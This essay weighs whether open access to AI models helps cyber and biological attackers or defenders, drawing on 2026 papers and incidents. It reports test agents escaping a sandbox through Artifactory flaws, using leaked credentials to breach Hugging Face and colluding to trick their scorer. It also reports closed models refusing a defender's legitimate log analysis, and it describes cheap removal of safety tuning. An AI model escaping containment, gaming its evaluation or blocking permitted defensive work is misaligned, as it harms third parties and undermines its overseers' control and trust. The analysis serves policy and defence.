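Even in software, defenders' later advantage depends on three assumptions in the simple model. One is that there are few enough flaws to find them all. In 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether finding flaws was worthwhile, since removing one from a very large number hardly changes what attackers can find. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, an attacker is practically certain to have a usable one even when both sides find 99% of them. Both would have to find 99.99% to reduce the chance to about 10%.

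Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has certain properties, could help defenders. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) credits Adam Chlipala with the argument that a proof permanently removes a whole category of flaws, whereas searching removes them one at a time.

Defenders must also install the fixes. If they fix only 90% of the flaws they find, an attacker still has a 65% chance of finding at least one open flaw in the ten-flaw system, even when both sides can find every flaw. That chance is slightly higher than at the start, when both sides could find only a tenth of the flaws. So at this rate of fixing, better models never make the system safer than it was at the start.

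The flaws that remain may also be worse than average. Sistany argues that companies tend to fix the easy flaws first and postpone those that would require redesigning part of the system, and that the postponed flaws are often valuable to attackers. He admits that some very dangerous flaws are easy to fix. A thief who steals a company's list of confirmed but unfixed flaws doesn't need to search for them at all.

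Models can write fixes as well as find flaws, but somebody still has to check that a fix works, make sure it breaks nothing else and get it to users. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, expect this work to become the bottleneck as flaws become easier to find. They are particularly worried about open-source projects, where a model can produce reports much faster than volunteers can review them. But they think defenders gain more from easier bug-finding than the headlines suggest, because a defender can use a rough report of a possible flaw to make a repair, while an attacker still has to turn it into an attack that works reliably on a protected system.

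Speeding up defenders as much as attackers may not be enough either. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models open flaws as a queue that shrinks when somebody patches or exploits one. In its example, five flaws appear per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5 and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI makes all three processes four times as fast, the queue stays the same length, but attackers exploit 8.24. If defenders don't speed up, attackers exploit 13.23.

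These figures make defensive AI look essential, but they are weaker evidence that equal access is harmful. Attackers exploit about 41% of the flaws both before and after the equal speed-up, so the number of successful attacks quadruples only because the example assumes four times as many flaws appear. If AI only helped people find existing flaws sooner, the losses would come earlier but might not be larger in total.

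*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, finds more alarmingly that doubling the abilities of both attackers and defenders can make the average number of attacks per flaw infinite. The paper assumes that each attacker working on a flaw attracts others. The average stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders can discover flaws and more slowly than they can patch them. In the paper's example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20, so each flaw is attacked 34 times on average. Doubling both sides' abilities raises attackers' growth to 0.55 but discovery to only 0.50. The average then has no limit, because a few flaws that stay undiscovered for a long time attract enormous numbers of attackers.

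This result depends on the questionable assumption that AI doubles the rate at which new attackers arrive (from 0.4 to 0.8) but not the rate at which existing attackers finish and leave (0.25). Attackers' growth therefore more than triples. If AI also helped attackers finish twice as fast, Cosandal and colleagues' formula would give about seven attacks per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. The mathematical model shows that equal improvements can make defenders worse off, but not that they usually will.

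The last requirement is that defenders have the resources to search. A downloadable model makes this easier, because no company or foreign government can cut off access to it. But *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, argues that the benefits of defensive AI go to those who can obtain, pay for and operate the best systems. A small hospital may have the same model as a criminal gang but no staff with time to use it.

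### Attackers who can choose their target

Many companies will not search for vulnerabilities even if they can. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install updates slowly. In one government survey the paper cites, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

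This neglect has been more rational than it looks, because skilled attackers are scarce and most small companies weren't worth their time. AI reduces the cost of each additional attack, so criminals can profitably attack companies they used to ignore. Murphy and Stone doubt that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result applies to such companies, because it assumes that defenders respond to the threat by investing more.

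The ten-flaw model supports them. If a company never looks for its flaws, an attacker who finds each one with probability *p* will have at least one usable flaw with a chance of

1 − (1 − *p*)^10

This is 65% when *p* is 0.1 and 99.9% when *p* is 0.5, and it doesn't fall as *p* increases further. An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can keep choosing companies like this one, even as the best defenders become almost impossible to break into. Such an attacker also needs very few defenders to fail. If 100 companies all searched well enough to reduce the attacker's chance to 9% each, the attacker would almost certainly have a way into at least one of them.

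When leading companies spend money on security, they also protect some smaller firms, such as those that use Apple's devices or keep their data on Google's servers. The total damage may also be tolerable if attackers can get into only the smaller and less important targets. But a poorly protected company may run a water supply or write software that thousands of others use.

One reply is that defenders don't have to find every flaw. They can put several barriers between an attacker and anything valuable, such as passwords, restricted permissions and software that looks for suspicious behaviour. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates that if each of *n* independent barriers fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attacks gets through them all is

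1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*

Even weak barriers make a strong defence when there are enough of them. If each one independently fails 43% of the time, ten barriers keep the chance of a break-in from five attacks to about 0.1%. About 25 barriers would keep it that low against a million attacks.

This is good news for defenders who can manage that many barriers, and it counters the common claim that attackers must win because they need to succeed only once. But companies that don't install updates seem unlikely to add 15 new barriers. Lohn also acknowledges that AI might weaken each barrier, and the calculation is very sensitive to this. If the failure rate rose from 43% to 60%, a million attacks on the same 25 barriers would have a 94% chance of at least one success. The barriers must also fail independently, which they won't if one stolen administrator password opens several. Lohn also notes that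 extra barriers can slow down and annoy the people who work behind them.

### When attacking stops being worthwhile

These calculations treat each side's effort as given, but attackers and defenders both decide how hard to try. Varian, whose work on weakest links assumed that everyone wanted the system to work, ended the same paper with notes on an adversary who wants it to fail. Let a unit of effort cost the defender *c* and the attacker *d*. The defender gains *v* if the system works, the attacker gains *w* if it fails, and the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. The attacker gives up if

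*c* / *v* < *d* / *w*

and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker away. If the inequality is reversed, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort and the attacker keeps up the pressure. (This is more of a rule of thumb than a theorem. The case in which the attacker fights on needs further assumptions about how the attacker's effort pays off.)

Suppose a company values a working system at $1 million and pays $100 for a unit of effort, a cost-to-value ratio of 0.0001. An attacker would gain $50,000 and pays $20 for a unit of effort, a ratio of 0.0004. The attacker gives up because its ratio is higher. If a new model halves the cost of effort for both, the company's ratio is still lower. On this view, equal access doesn't change who prevails as long as it reduces both sides' costs in the same proportion.

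Giving everyone the same model might not favour defenders, because an attacker can leave nearly all the work to the model while the company still has to test each fix and keep its business running. If the model cuts the attacker's cost by 90% and the company's by half, the attacker's ratio falls from 0.0004 to 0.00004 and the company's from 0.0001 to 0.00005, so the advantage shifts to the attacker.

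A company may also undervalue its own defence. If a break-in would cost the company $100,000 and its customers $900,000, *v* is only $100,000 to the company. Its original ratio is then 0.001, which is worse than the attacker's 0.0004, so the attacker prevails even though defence would be well worth the money to society. The problem is again a low borne share, but here it leads the victim to spend too little on protection, whereas before it led the user to take too many risks.

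In Varian's model, higher costs can make a thief give up, but they have little effect on someone who places an enormous value on mass harm, because the costs remain tiny relative to that value.

### When publishing knowledge protects people

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what determines whether publishing a scientific discovery does more to protect people than to help criminals. They were responding to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics of the staged release borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe thought the argument worked well for software but might not work for AI.

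Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. It helps defenders more if they didn't already have the knowledge, if many people will work on a solution, if a good solution exists, and if that solution is easy to distribute. The last two conditions tend to hold for software, since a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically.

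In other fields, publishing this kind of knowledge helps defenders much less. In 2003 a researcher published how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only completely effective remedy was to stop using master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so knowing how to make them may not lead to protection. Blueprints for a centrifuge that enriches uranium help a country make a nuclear bomb, but they are no use for designing better bunkers.

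Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws because it often exploits people's habits. Criminals who fake a chief executive's voice rely on people recognising each other by voice, which no patch can change. But when a model's main use to an attacker is finding software flaws, the comparison with computer security fits much better than it did for GPT-2.

Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who gain the most from a publication because they are skilled enough to use its findings but not to discover them independently. Publishing a model's weights is especially useful to people who couldn't afford to train one. A model that can do the work for its user also extends the zone to people who would never have understood a research paper. These include both criminals with no training and small companies with no security staff, so it matters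 a great deal which group uses the model more.

### Whether the balance ever shifts

Advocates can also argue that people have often worried that new technology would favour attackers, yet the balance between attack and defence has changed little. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, observes that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s without attackers or defenders winning in computer security. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold, and biological attacks have not noticeably increased. The share of people who die in war varied a lot between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-term trend, even though armies went from swords to aircraft.

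He tentatively suggests that this is because nearly all attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers, so a technology that favours one activity gives neither side a lasting advantage. In a follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, he adds that defenders can afford to spend more on stopping a new weapon when it threatens more, and they adjust their spending accordingly. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than the carrier.

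This is a useful correction to predictions that consider only what attackers will do with AI, and it probably explains a lot about states and large companies. It is less convincing where the potential victims would bear only part of the loss, or where no countermeasure exists. Defenders also need time to adjust and may suffer heavy losses before they do.

In a reply to Tabarrok's post, Ben Stewart pointed out that cannons made castles obsolete and that machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders in the First World War, so the balance between attack and defence does shift. Deaths in war are a poor measure of that balance, because they also depend on how often leaders choose to fight. Wei Dai also replied, noting that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon isn't also a defender, so Tabarrok's explanation leaves out the case he began his post with.

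A long-run average of war deaths, like the record of biological attacks, is poor evidence about rare, extremely large losses. Another commenter, gwern, gave the example of nuclear weapons far bigger or more poisonous than any governments have built. Few scientists doubt that such weapons are possible, but they don't appear in the record of war deaths, and fewer than ten governments have ever been in a position to consider building them. The record also cannot include a catastrophe that left nobody to write it down. Defenders may usually win, but people who could recover from many small defeats might not recover from a single very large one.

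Societies normally deal with a dangerous technology by using early versions, seeing what goes wrong and improving them. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1* argues that they can't rely on this when an early failure might be a catastrophe. Similarly, even if AI favours defenders in the end, a catastrophe could happen before then. In the ten-flaw example, the danger is greatest halfway through, when each side can find about half of the flaws.

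## Has defence kept up in cybersecurity, and could it in biology?

In cybersecurity, defence has kept up with AI where defenders have skilled staff, capable models and systems they can change quickly. Many hospitals, water companies and small firms have none of these. Biological defence is much further behind. AI can help scientists design a vaccine in days, but testing it, manufacturing it and giving it to billions of people then takes months.

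### Attacks that AI carries out

Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI had already run cyberattacks in the real world, including large ones for state-sponsored espionage. He expects AI to become the main way people carry out cyberattacks. In June, the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, and its counterparts in four allied countries warned in a joint statement that AI was rapidly transforming cyber risk.

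On 27 August, more than 100 companies in the technology industry gave a more specific warning. Their open letter, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), said that organisations had only months to prepare. The companies expected many attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services as hacking skill became cheaper. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they added that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses.

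Many of these companies sell AI or security services, so they stand to gain if their readers are worried. Some also see far more attacks than anyone else. Either way, their warnings are weaker evidence than a record of whether attackers exploited a flaw before defenders fixed it. Outsiders can rarely reconstruct such a record, but OpenAI published one for a breach in July 2026, in which the attackers were its own models.

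### How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, which run commands and pursue a task over many steps, in an isolated environment without direct internet access. They could get the software packages they needed only through Artifactory, a program made by JFrog.

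According to OpenAI's technical report, agents took control of Artifactory on 26 June through a previously unknown flaw. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Artifactory stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, tightened its settings and reported the flaw to JFrog. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents used a different unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

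OpenAI's repair therefore lasted about a day, and many businesses take far longer than that to install a security update. The comparison is a little unfair because few attackers have OpenAI's models and computing power, and its agents had been probing Artifactory since May. But repairing one flaw does little to stop an attacker who can find another the next day.

Once online, the agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. On 10 July one of them found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle the site's datasets, gained administrator control of a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that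 about 1,200 agents had been using an improvised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and no malicious user took part. Greenblatt found that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee told readers of the company's investigation that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

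The breach is therefore no evidence of how many people want to cause harm, but it is good evidence of ability, since the agents broke into a real company that was defending itself. The simulated networks in AISI's tests could only approximate that. The breach also gives some support to the fear of concentrated power. In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg wrote that the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, and a ban on open weights would not have prevented the attack.

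### How Hugging Face defended itself

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms the most widely repeated part of the story, that the company turned to an open-weight model after closed models refused to help. The company's AI-assisted monitoring had flagged an intrusion. To find out what the attacker had done, staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events using leading models, which they accessed through commercial services. The services blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune reported that the closed models were Anthropic's.

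Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords it contained, inside the company. At the time, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July, two days after it noticed suspicious activity on its own network and five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

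Willison (2026) thinks the incident makes the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting computer security. He is right that a safeguard delayed a defender while the attacker faced none. If Hugging Face had been unable to download a capable model, it would have had to do the analysis by hand or persuade a company to lift its restrictions during the emergency.

Advocates of unrestricted models can claim only part of this success. Zuckerberg wrote that companies such as Hugging Face had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities", but Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the investigation and does not mention using it to write the repairs or altering it to remove its refusals. The case is therefore stronger evidence for open weights than for unrestricted models, although the difference is small in hacking, where the best open models refuse very little. Hugging Face also wrote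 that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

The defender's model was also weaker than the attacker's. Hugging Face contained the intrusion anyway, so defenders don't always need an equally capable model. But the agents had already spent a weekend inside its systems, and investigating a break-in is easier than preventing one.

Hugging Face also had unusual advantages, including its own AI engineers and the computers to run a very large model. It advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. A hospital with two IT staff would find it easier to obtain the weights than to run and use the model. The security training organisation SANS, one of whose writers worked on a review of the incident, has simpler advice that such a hospital might manage. It says that rebuilding machines from clean copies may be better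 than working out exactly what happened, because AI attackers can leave large amounts of false evidence by accident.

Safeguards had caused a similar dispute in June. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes Amazon's concern that users could trick Anthropic's model Fable into writing "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate a flaw. Attackers can use these programs to break in, but security teams also use them to understand flaws and check repairs, so a model that never wrote them would be less useful to both.

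### Finding flaws and proving they are gone

The breach led to repairs. Willison notes that the next version of Artifactory listed eight security flaws credited to OpenAI. Every company that installs the update is safe from those eight flaws, including companies that no attacker had reached yet.

A more ambitious approach is formal verification, which used to take too much work to be practical for nearly all software. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, pieces of code that many other programs use.

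Programmers often check a library by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes, but this can't rule out crashes on inputs they didn't try. According to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), the project's researchers took existing tests of this kind and turned each into a mathematical statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, so nobody could test them all. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and a separate program checked it. The proofs totalled about 180 million lines, roughly 33 for each machine instruction in a typical program.

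Claude couldn't prove that an unsafe program was safe, so the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them. In the ten-flaw example, a proof raises the defender's chance of finding each flaw of the relevant kind to 100%, so an attacker with a better model gains nothing by searching for more of them.

Zuckerberg expects AI to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure" in this way, and thinks wide access to hacking ability will then definitely favour defenders. The 123 libraries make this more believable than it was a year ago, but they leave much uncovered. The proofs rule out memory errors, a common and dangerous kind of flaw, but a program without them can still accept the wrong password. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof covers only the model and specification somebody chose,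 and that choosing these well is now the bottleneck. (Their company sells this service.) The proofs also apply only to code compiled for RISC-V chips, which few ordinary computers use, although the bug fixes help on any chip.

Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three barriers to wider use: a lack of suitable tools, cost, and the possibility that nobody adopts the verified code. Cheap proofs mainly remove the cost barrier. A proof about the new version of a library does not protect a water company that still runs a ten-year-old version. Nor would a proof about a library have stopped OpenAI's agents from using passwords that people had left in a public dataset.

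### Weaknesses in cryptography

Defenders are slowest when a flaw is in the mathematics that many systems share. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The two companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

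Organisations can't fix this with an ordinary update, because the affected systems have to switch to different algorithms. The recommended replacements are the post-quantum standards, which mathematicians designed to resist future quantum computers and which don't share the newly found weaknesses. The switch was under way before the announcement, but it is slow:

| Who has to switch | Target |
|---|---|
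| Suppliers of new equipment for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 |
| Google | 2029 |
| Cloudflare | 2029 |
| US federal government | 2030, previously 2035 |

The dates for the American government and Google come from Otto (2026), *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, set its own date in April. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish several years earlier than they had planned before.

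AI can find weaknesses much faster than this. In July Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing documents. The attack halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours, on a method that experts had already examined for two years. No working system relied on HAWK, so the discovery did no damage. If banks had already adopted it, they would have needed years to replace it.

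Defenders have had a head start so far because the companies that found the latest weaknesses reported them privately, but it may be short. Nobody has shown that open models trail closed ones in cryptography by the same four to seven months as in hacking. If they do, people might be able to find the same weaknesses with a downloaded model sometime in 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would have nearly finished their own switch by then, but the federal government would have up to three years to go. If the unreleased models had been available to everyone from the start, attackers could have begun searching on the same day as defenders, and defenders would have had far more to do.

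Some systems may never switch to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA warned that some equipment people buy today may be impossible to secure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). It added that foreign adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages. If they later learn to break the encryption, they can read those messages, and no later repair will protect them. A security executive told Otto that the switch would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations without the money or staff to move quickly.

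Defence has done better where a few companies can act for everyone else. Over two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare's network already uses post-quantum encryption, probably because most people use one of a few browsers that update automatically. But the switch to post-quantum methods has barely begun for authentication, which proves a website's identity.

The replacements may eventually need replacing too. In the same week, Anthropic published research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident in the math" over the long run. Officials now emphasise being able to replace an algorithm quickly as much as choosing the right one.

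### Amodei's argument about biology

Amodei thinks defenders have a reasonable chance in cybersecurity if they invest enough, but he is much more pessimistic about biology. In the July statement that Anthropic published, he answered the technology companies' claim that wide access to AI helps defenders by saying the opposite was at least as likely. A capable enough model might let someone quickly use widely available materials to turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, whereas defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case".

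The difference, as Amodei explains in his earlier essay, is that a contagious disease spreads by itself, so an attacker has to release it only once. Defenders have to notice it, identify it, and organise vaccination and treatment for enormous numbers of people. Unless they are extremely fast, much of the harm will happen before they can respond. He allows that new technology might one day reverse the attacker's advantage.

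Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells closed models, and some people accused him of wanting to ban open ones to protect its business. He replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that he wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also presented the biological asymmetry as a worry that such tests should settle. The tests could settle only half of it, because they can measure how much a model would help an attacker but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its population.

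### Why nobody can patch a human body

Software is unusually easy to repair. Its makers can read the code, change the faulty line and test the new version on a machine identical to millions of others, then send it to all of them overnight. If an attacker breaks in before the fix arrives, the owner can wipe the machine and restore it from a copy, as Hugging Face did with its compromised servers.

The human immune system can't be rewritten like software. Doctors can only train it to recognise a particular threat, usually one virus or a few close relatives, so an attacker could choose a different virus. Because people's bodies differ, a vaccine that is safe for one person may harm another, so researchers have to test it on thousands of volunteers and wait for the results. Each person then has to be vaccinated individually, and may refuse. Unlike lost data, people who die can't be restored from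 a backup.

In some respects, these are differences of degree. An old hospital scanner whose maker has gone out of business is about as hard to protect against a new attack as a person is against a new pathogen. But its owner can disconnect it from the network, while people still have to share air with others.

### How quickly vaccines could arrive

The COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever made. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the United States authorised its first vaccine 11 months later. More than 1.5 million people had died by then. Amodei's "multi-year" timescale is too long for inventing and approving a vaccine, but it is fair for protecting the whole world, since most people in poor countries were still waiting for a first dose a year after that authorisation.

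Designing the vaccine took very little of this time. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* notes that developers can design an mRNA vaccine, which carries genetic instructions for part of a virus, within days of learning the virus's sequence. A model that did this ten times faster would save a few days out of 11 months. This weakens Zuckerberg's general argument that defenders will win because they have more computing power. More computing power can find more software flaws, but it cannot shorten the wait in a clinical trial to see which volunteers get ill.

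Zuckerberg's proposal to streamline how regulators test and approve new treatments is more relevant. Faster approval alone would save little time, at least in an emergency. American regulators took three weeks to authorise that first vaccine, about 6% of the total time. Larger savings would have to come from shortening the trials and building factories in advance. The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut the whole process to 100 days, but no one has yet done that for a new pandemic.

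Even 100 days could be too long. Suppose that 100 people have caught a new disease when work on a vaccine begins, and that the number doubles every week. The total after *t* days is

100 × 2^(*t*/7)

which is about 2 million after 100 days. At the same pace it would pass the number of people on Earth after about six months. (A real epidemic slows down before then because it runs out of people to infect.) The first doses would also arrive long before the last. If factories made a billion doses a month and everyone needed two, the world would wait another 16 months for enough.

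### Slowing the spread

Measures that work before there is a vaccine can make more difference than a faster vaccine. In the same example, noticing the disease three weeks earlier would mean starting with an eighth as many cases and having about 250,000 after 100 days. If other measures instead slowed the spread so that cases doubled every three weeks, there would be about 2,700 cases after 100 days.

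Earlier detection is becoming possible. Doctors usually discover a new disease when patients develop strange symptoms, which could be far too late if the disease takes weeks to make people ill. Researchers at the Nucleic Acid Observatory instead sequence all the genetic material in samples such as sewage and look for anything suspicious. EA Crux Project says this can reveal a new threat before anyone recognises a pandemic. But it can't detect a disease until some people have caught it, and it helps only in places that collect samples.

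Masks and clean air can protect people even when nobody has identified the disease. The filter in an N95 mask must stop at least 95% of very small test particles. A mask that fits badly protects much less. Hospitals ran short of good masks in 2020, so governments would have to buy them before an attack. According to EA Crux Project, lamps that emit far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, can inactivate more than 95% of airborne pathogens in occupied rooms without harming people.

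Such a lamp protects only the room it is in. Suppose each infected person would infect three others, all through the air. To stop the epidemic from growing, defenders have to prevent two-thirds of infections. If lamps prevent 95% of infections in the rooms that have them, they have to be in the rooms where about 70% of all infections would otherwise happen. If only 10% would happen in those rooms, the lamps prevent 9.5% of infections and the epidemic keeps growing. The technology is promising, but people would have to install it in a great many offices, schools and homes, and Amodei still lists it among the things that need research funding.

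Advocates of wide access could fairly say that masks, lamps and sewage tests don't require anyone to restrict a model and would also help against natural pandemics. But for now defenders have only a small part of what they would need, and a model that makes attacks easier could spread within hours.

### Controlling the materials

Zuckerberg would rather restrict the physical materials an attacker needs to buy. He expects these to be easier to control than knowledge, which seems right, since an attacker can't download a biological virus or lab equipment. His approach also fits the argument for unrestricted models, because what a model tells an attacker matters much less if they can't obtain the materials.

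The many companies that make genetic material to order could check each order for the sequences of dangerous pathogens. This is the most obvious control, but at present it hardly exists. American federal law did not require such checks when Amodei wrote his essay. He cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, which killed tens of millions of people.

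Screening can also fail because of one careless supplier anywhere. Better screening at every company would help less than one might expect if the companies worked alone. If each of the 38 caught 95% of dangerous orders, and their mistakes were independent, someone who tried them all would have an 86% chance of getting past at least one. That chance would fall to about 5% if the first company to catch an order warned the others and the police. A law requiring suppliers to report suspicious orders could therefore matter as much as one requiring them to screen.

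Amodei also supports compulsory screening, so he and Zuckerberg disagree mainly about what should happen until it is in place. Amodei thinks screening should add to safeguards on AI models, not replace them. Zuckerberg accepts some safeguards too, but he relies more on controlling materials. That would be safer if the controls were already in place before people could download models capable of guiding an attack.

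## Would alignment tuning or restricted access do better?

Restricted access does better than alignment tuning at stopping malicious users, but only until they can download a model that is nearly as capable. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, tuning gives little protection on its own because users can undo it. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data may protect people better than tuning does, at least in biology.

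### Four ways to release a model

A developer with a new language model has at least four choices, which differ in what they give the most dangerous user and what they cost everybody else:

| Release | What the worst user gets | What it costs everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Raw base model | All the model's knowledge, after some further training to make it follow instructions | The model is awkward to use as it comes |
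| Tuned open-weight model | The same knowledge in a convenient form, once somebody removes the refusals | Some refusals, which honest users can remove too |
| Tuned model served with monitoring | Whatever gets past the safeguards before the company notices | Blocked requests, less privacy, dependence on the company |
| Open model trained without hazardous knowledge | A model that still has to learn the dangerous subject | Worse help in that subject, including for honest scientists |

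Only monitoring makes users bear more of the harm they cause. Customers have accounts and leave records, so the police are more likely to find them. That gives a fraudster or a careless user a reason to hold back, though not someone who is ready to die. A person running a private copy is equally hard to trace whichever of the three open models they use.

Monitoring also helps answer the objection that one malicious user can be enough. When the weights are public, one skilled person can remove the refusals and share the modified model with everybody. On a hosted model, each attacker has to get past the safeguards or learn a trick from someone who has, and the company can then block that trick for all users.

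A company that controls a model can help defence keep up with attack by giving the model to defenders first. In the ten-flaw example, giving the better model to the defender alone, rather than to both sides, more than halved the attacker's chance of having a usable flaw. A developer gives up this head start if it publishes the weights immediately.

Publishing only raw base models would mostly inconvenience beginners. These models don't reliably follow instructions, which makes them look like the safest open models, but people can teach them to do so for far less than they cost to train. They also haven't been trained to refuse requests.

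### Why tuning alone protects so little

Researchers have shown many times that people can undo alignment tuning cheaply. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one team removed the safety training from a large version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 in computing. Another found that further training on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own paperwork may accidentally damage the safeguards.

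Safeguards designed to survive retraining have not done much better. Researchers often measure their strength by how many training steps, or small adjustments to the model's weights, an attacker needs to undo them. Casper and colleagues found that developers of these safeguards often report resistance to thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best last only several hundred steps, and the more resistant ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda published in August 2026, still gives several hundred steps as the state of the art.

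Refusals stop people who use an open model as released. They should reduce harms that follow the sum rule, such as faked images of classmates, roughly in proportion to the number of people who don't bother to find an altered copy. They do very little to prevent weakest-link harms, because anyone serious enough to attempt mass murder will probably make the effort to find one.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

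Developers have more success when they remove dangerous material before training. Casper's group and the Singapore agenda both describe work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models that relied on safeguards added after training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

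Wallace and colleagues, however, found that filtering had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but they can't easily compare the two cases because developers seldom disclose how much data they removed. The evidence so far suggests that filtering works for whole fields of science or engineering, but works badly for narrow topics and for general behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests.

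Even good filtering only slows an attacker down. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and nobody knows how hard it would be to collect suitable training material. A filtered model can also answer questions about a subject it was not trained on if someone gives it a textbook or scientific paper. Researchers have not properly tested on large models how much worse it would then do than a model trained on the subject.

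Filtering suits biology much better than hacking. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw has to understand how someone could exploit it, so a model with no information about attacks would be of little use to defenders. Few people outside virology need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, and virologists could use a hosted model that requires proof of identity. Defenders are also slowest in biology, so the public most needs protection in the field where filtering does them the least harm.

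### What monitoring can and can't stop

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had unusually strict safeguards. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block anything that looks like a harmful hacking task. Anthropic set them to block many probably innocent requests, so that a user who found a small gap in them would usually reach only harmless material. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

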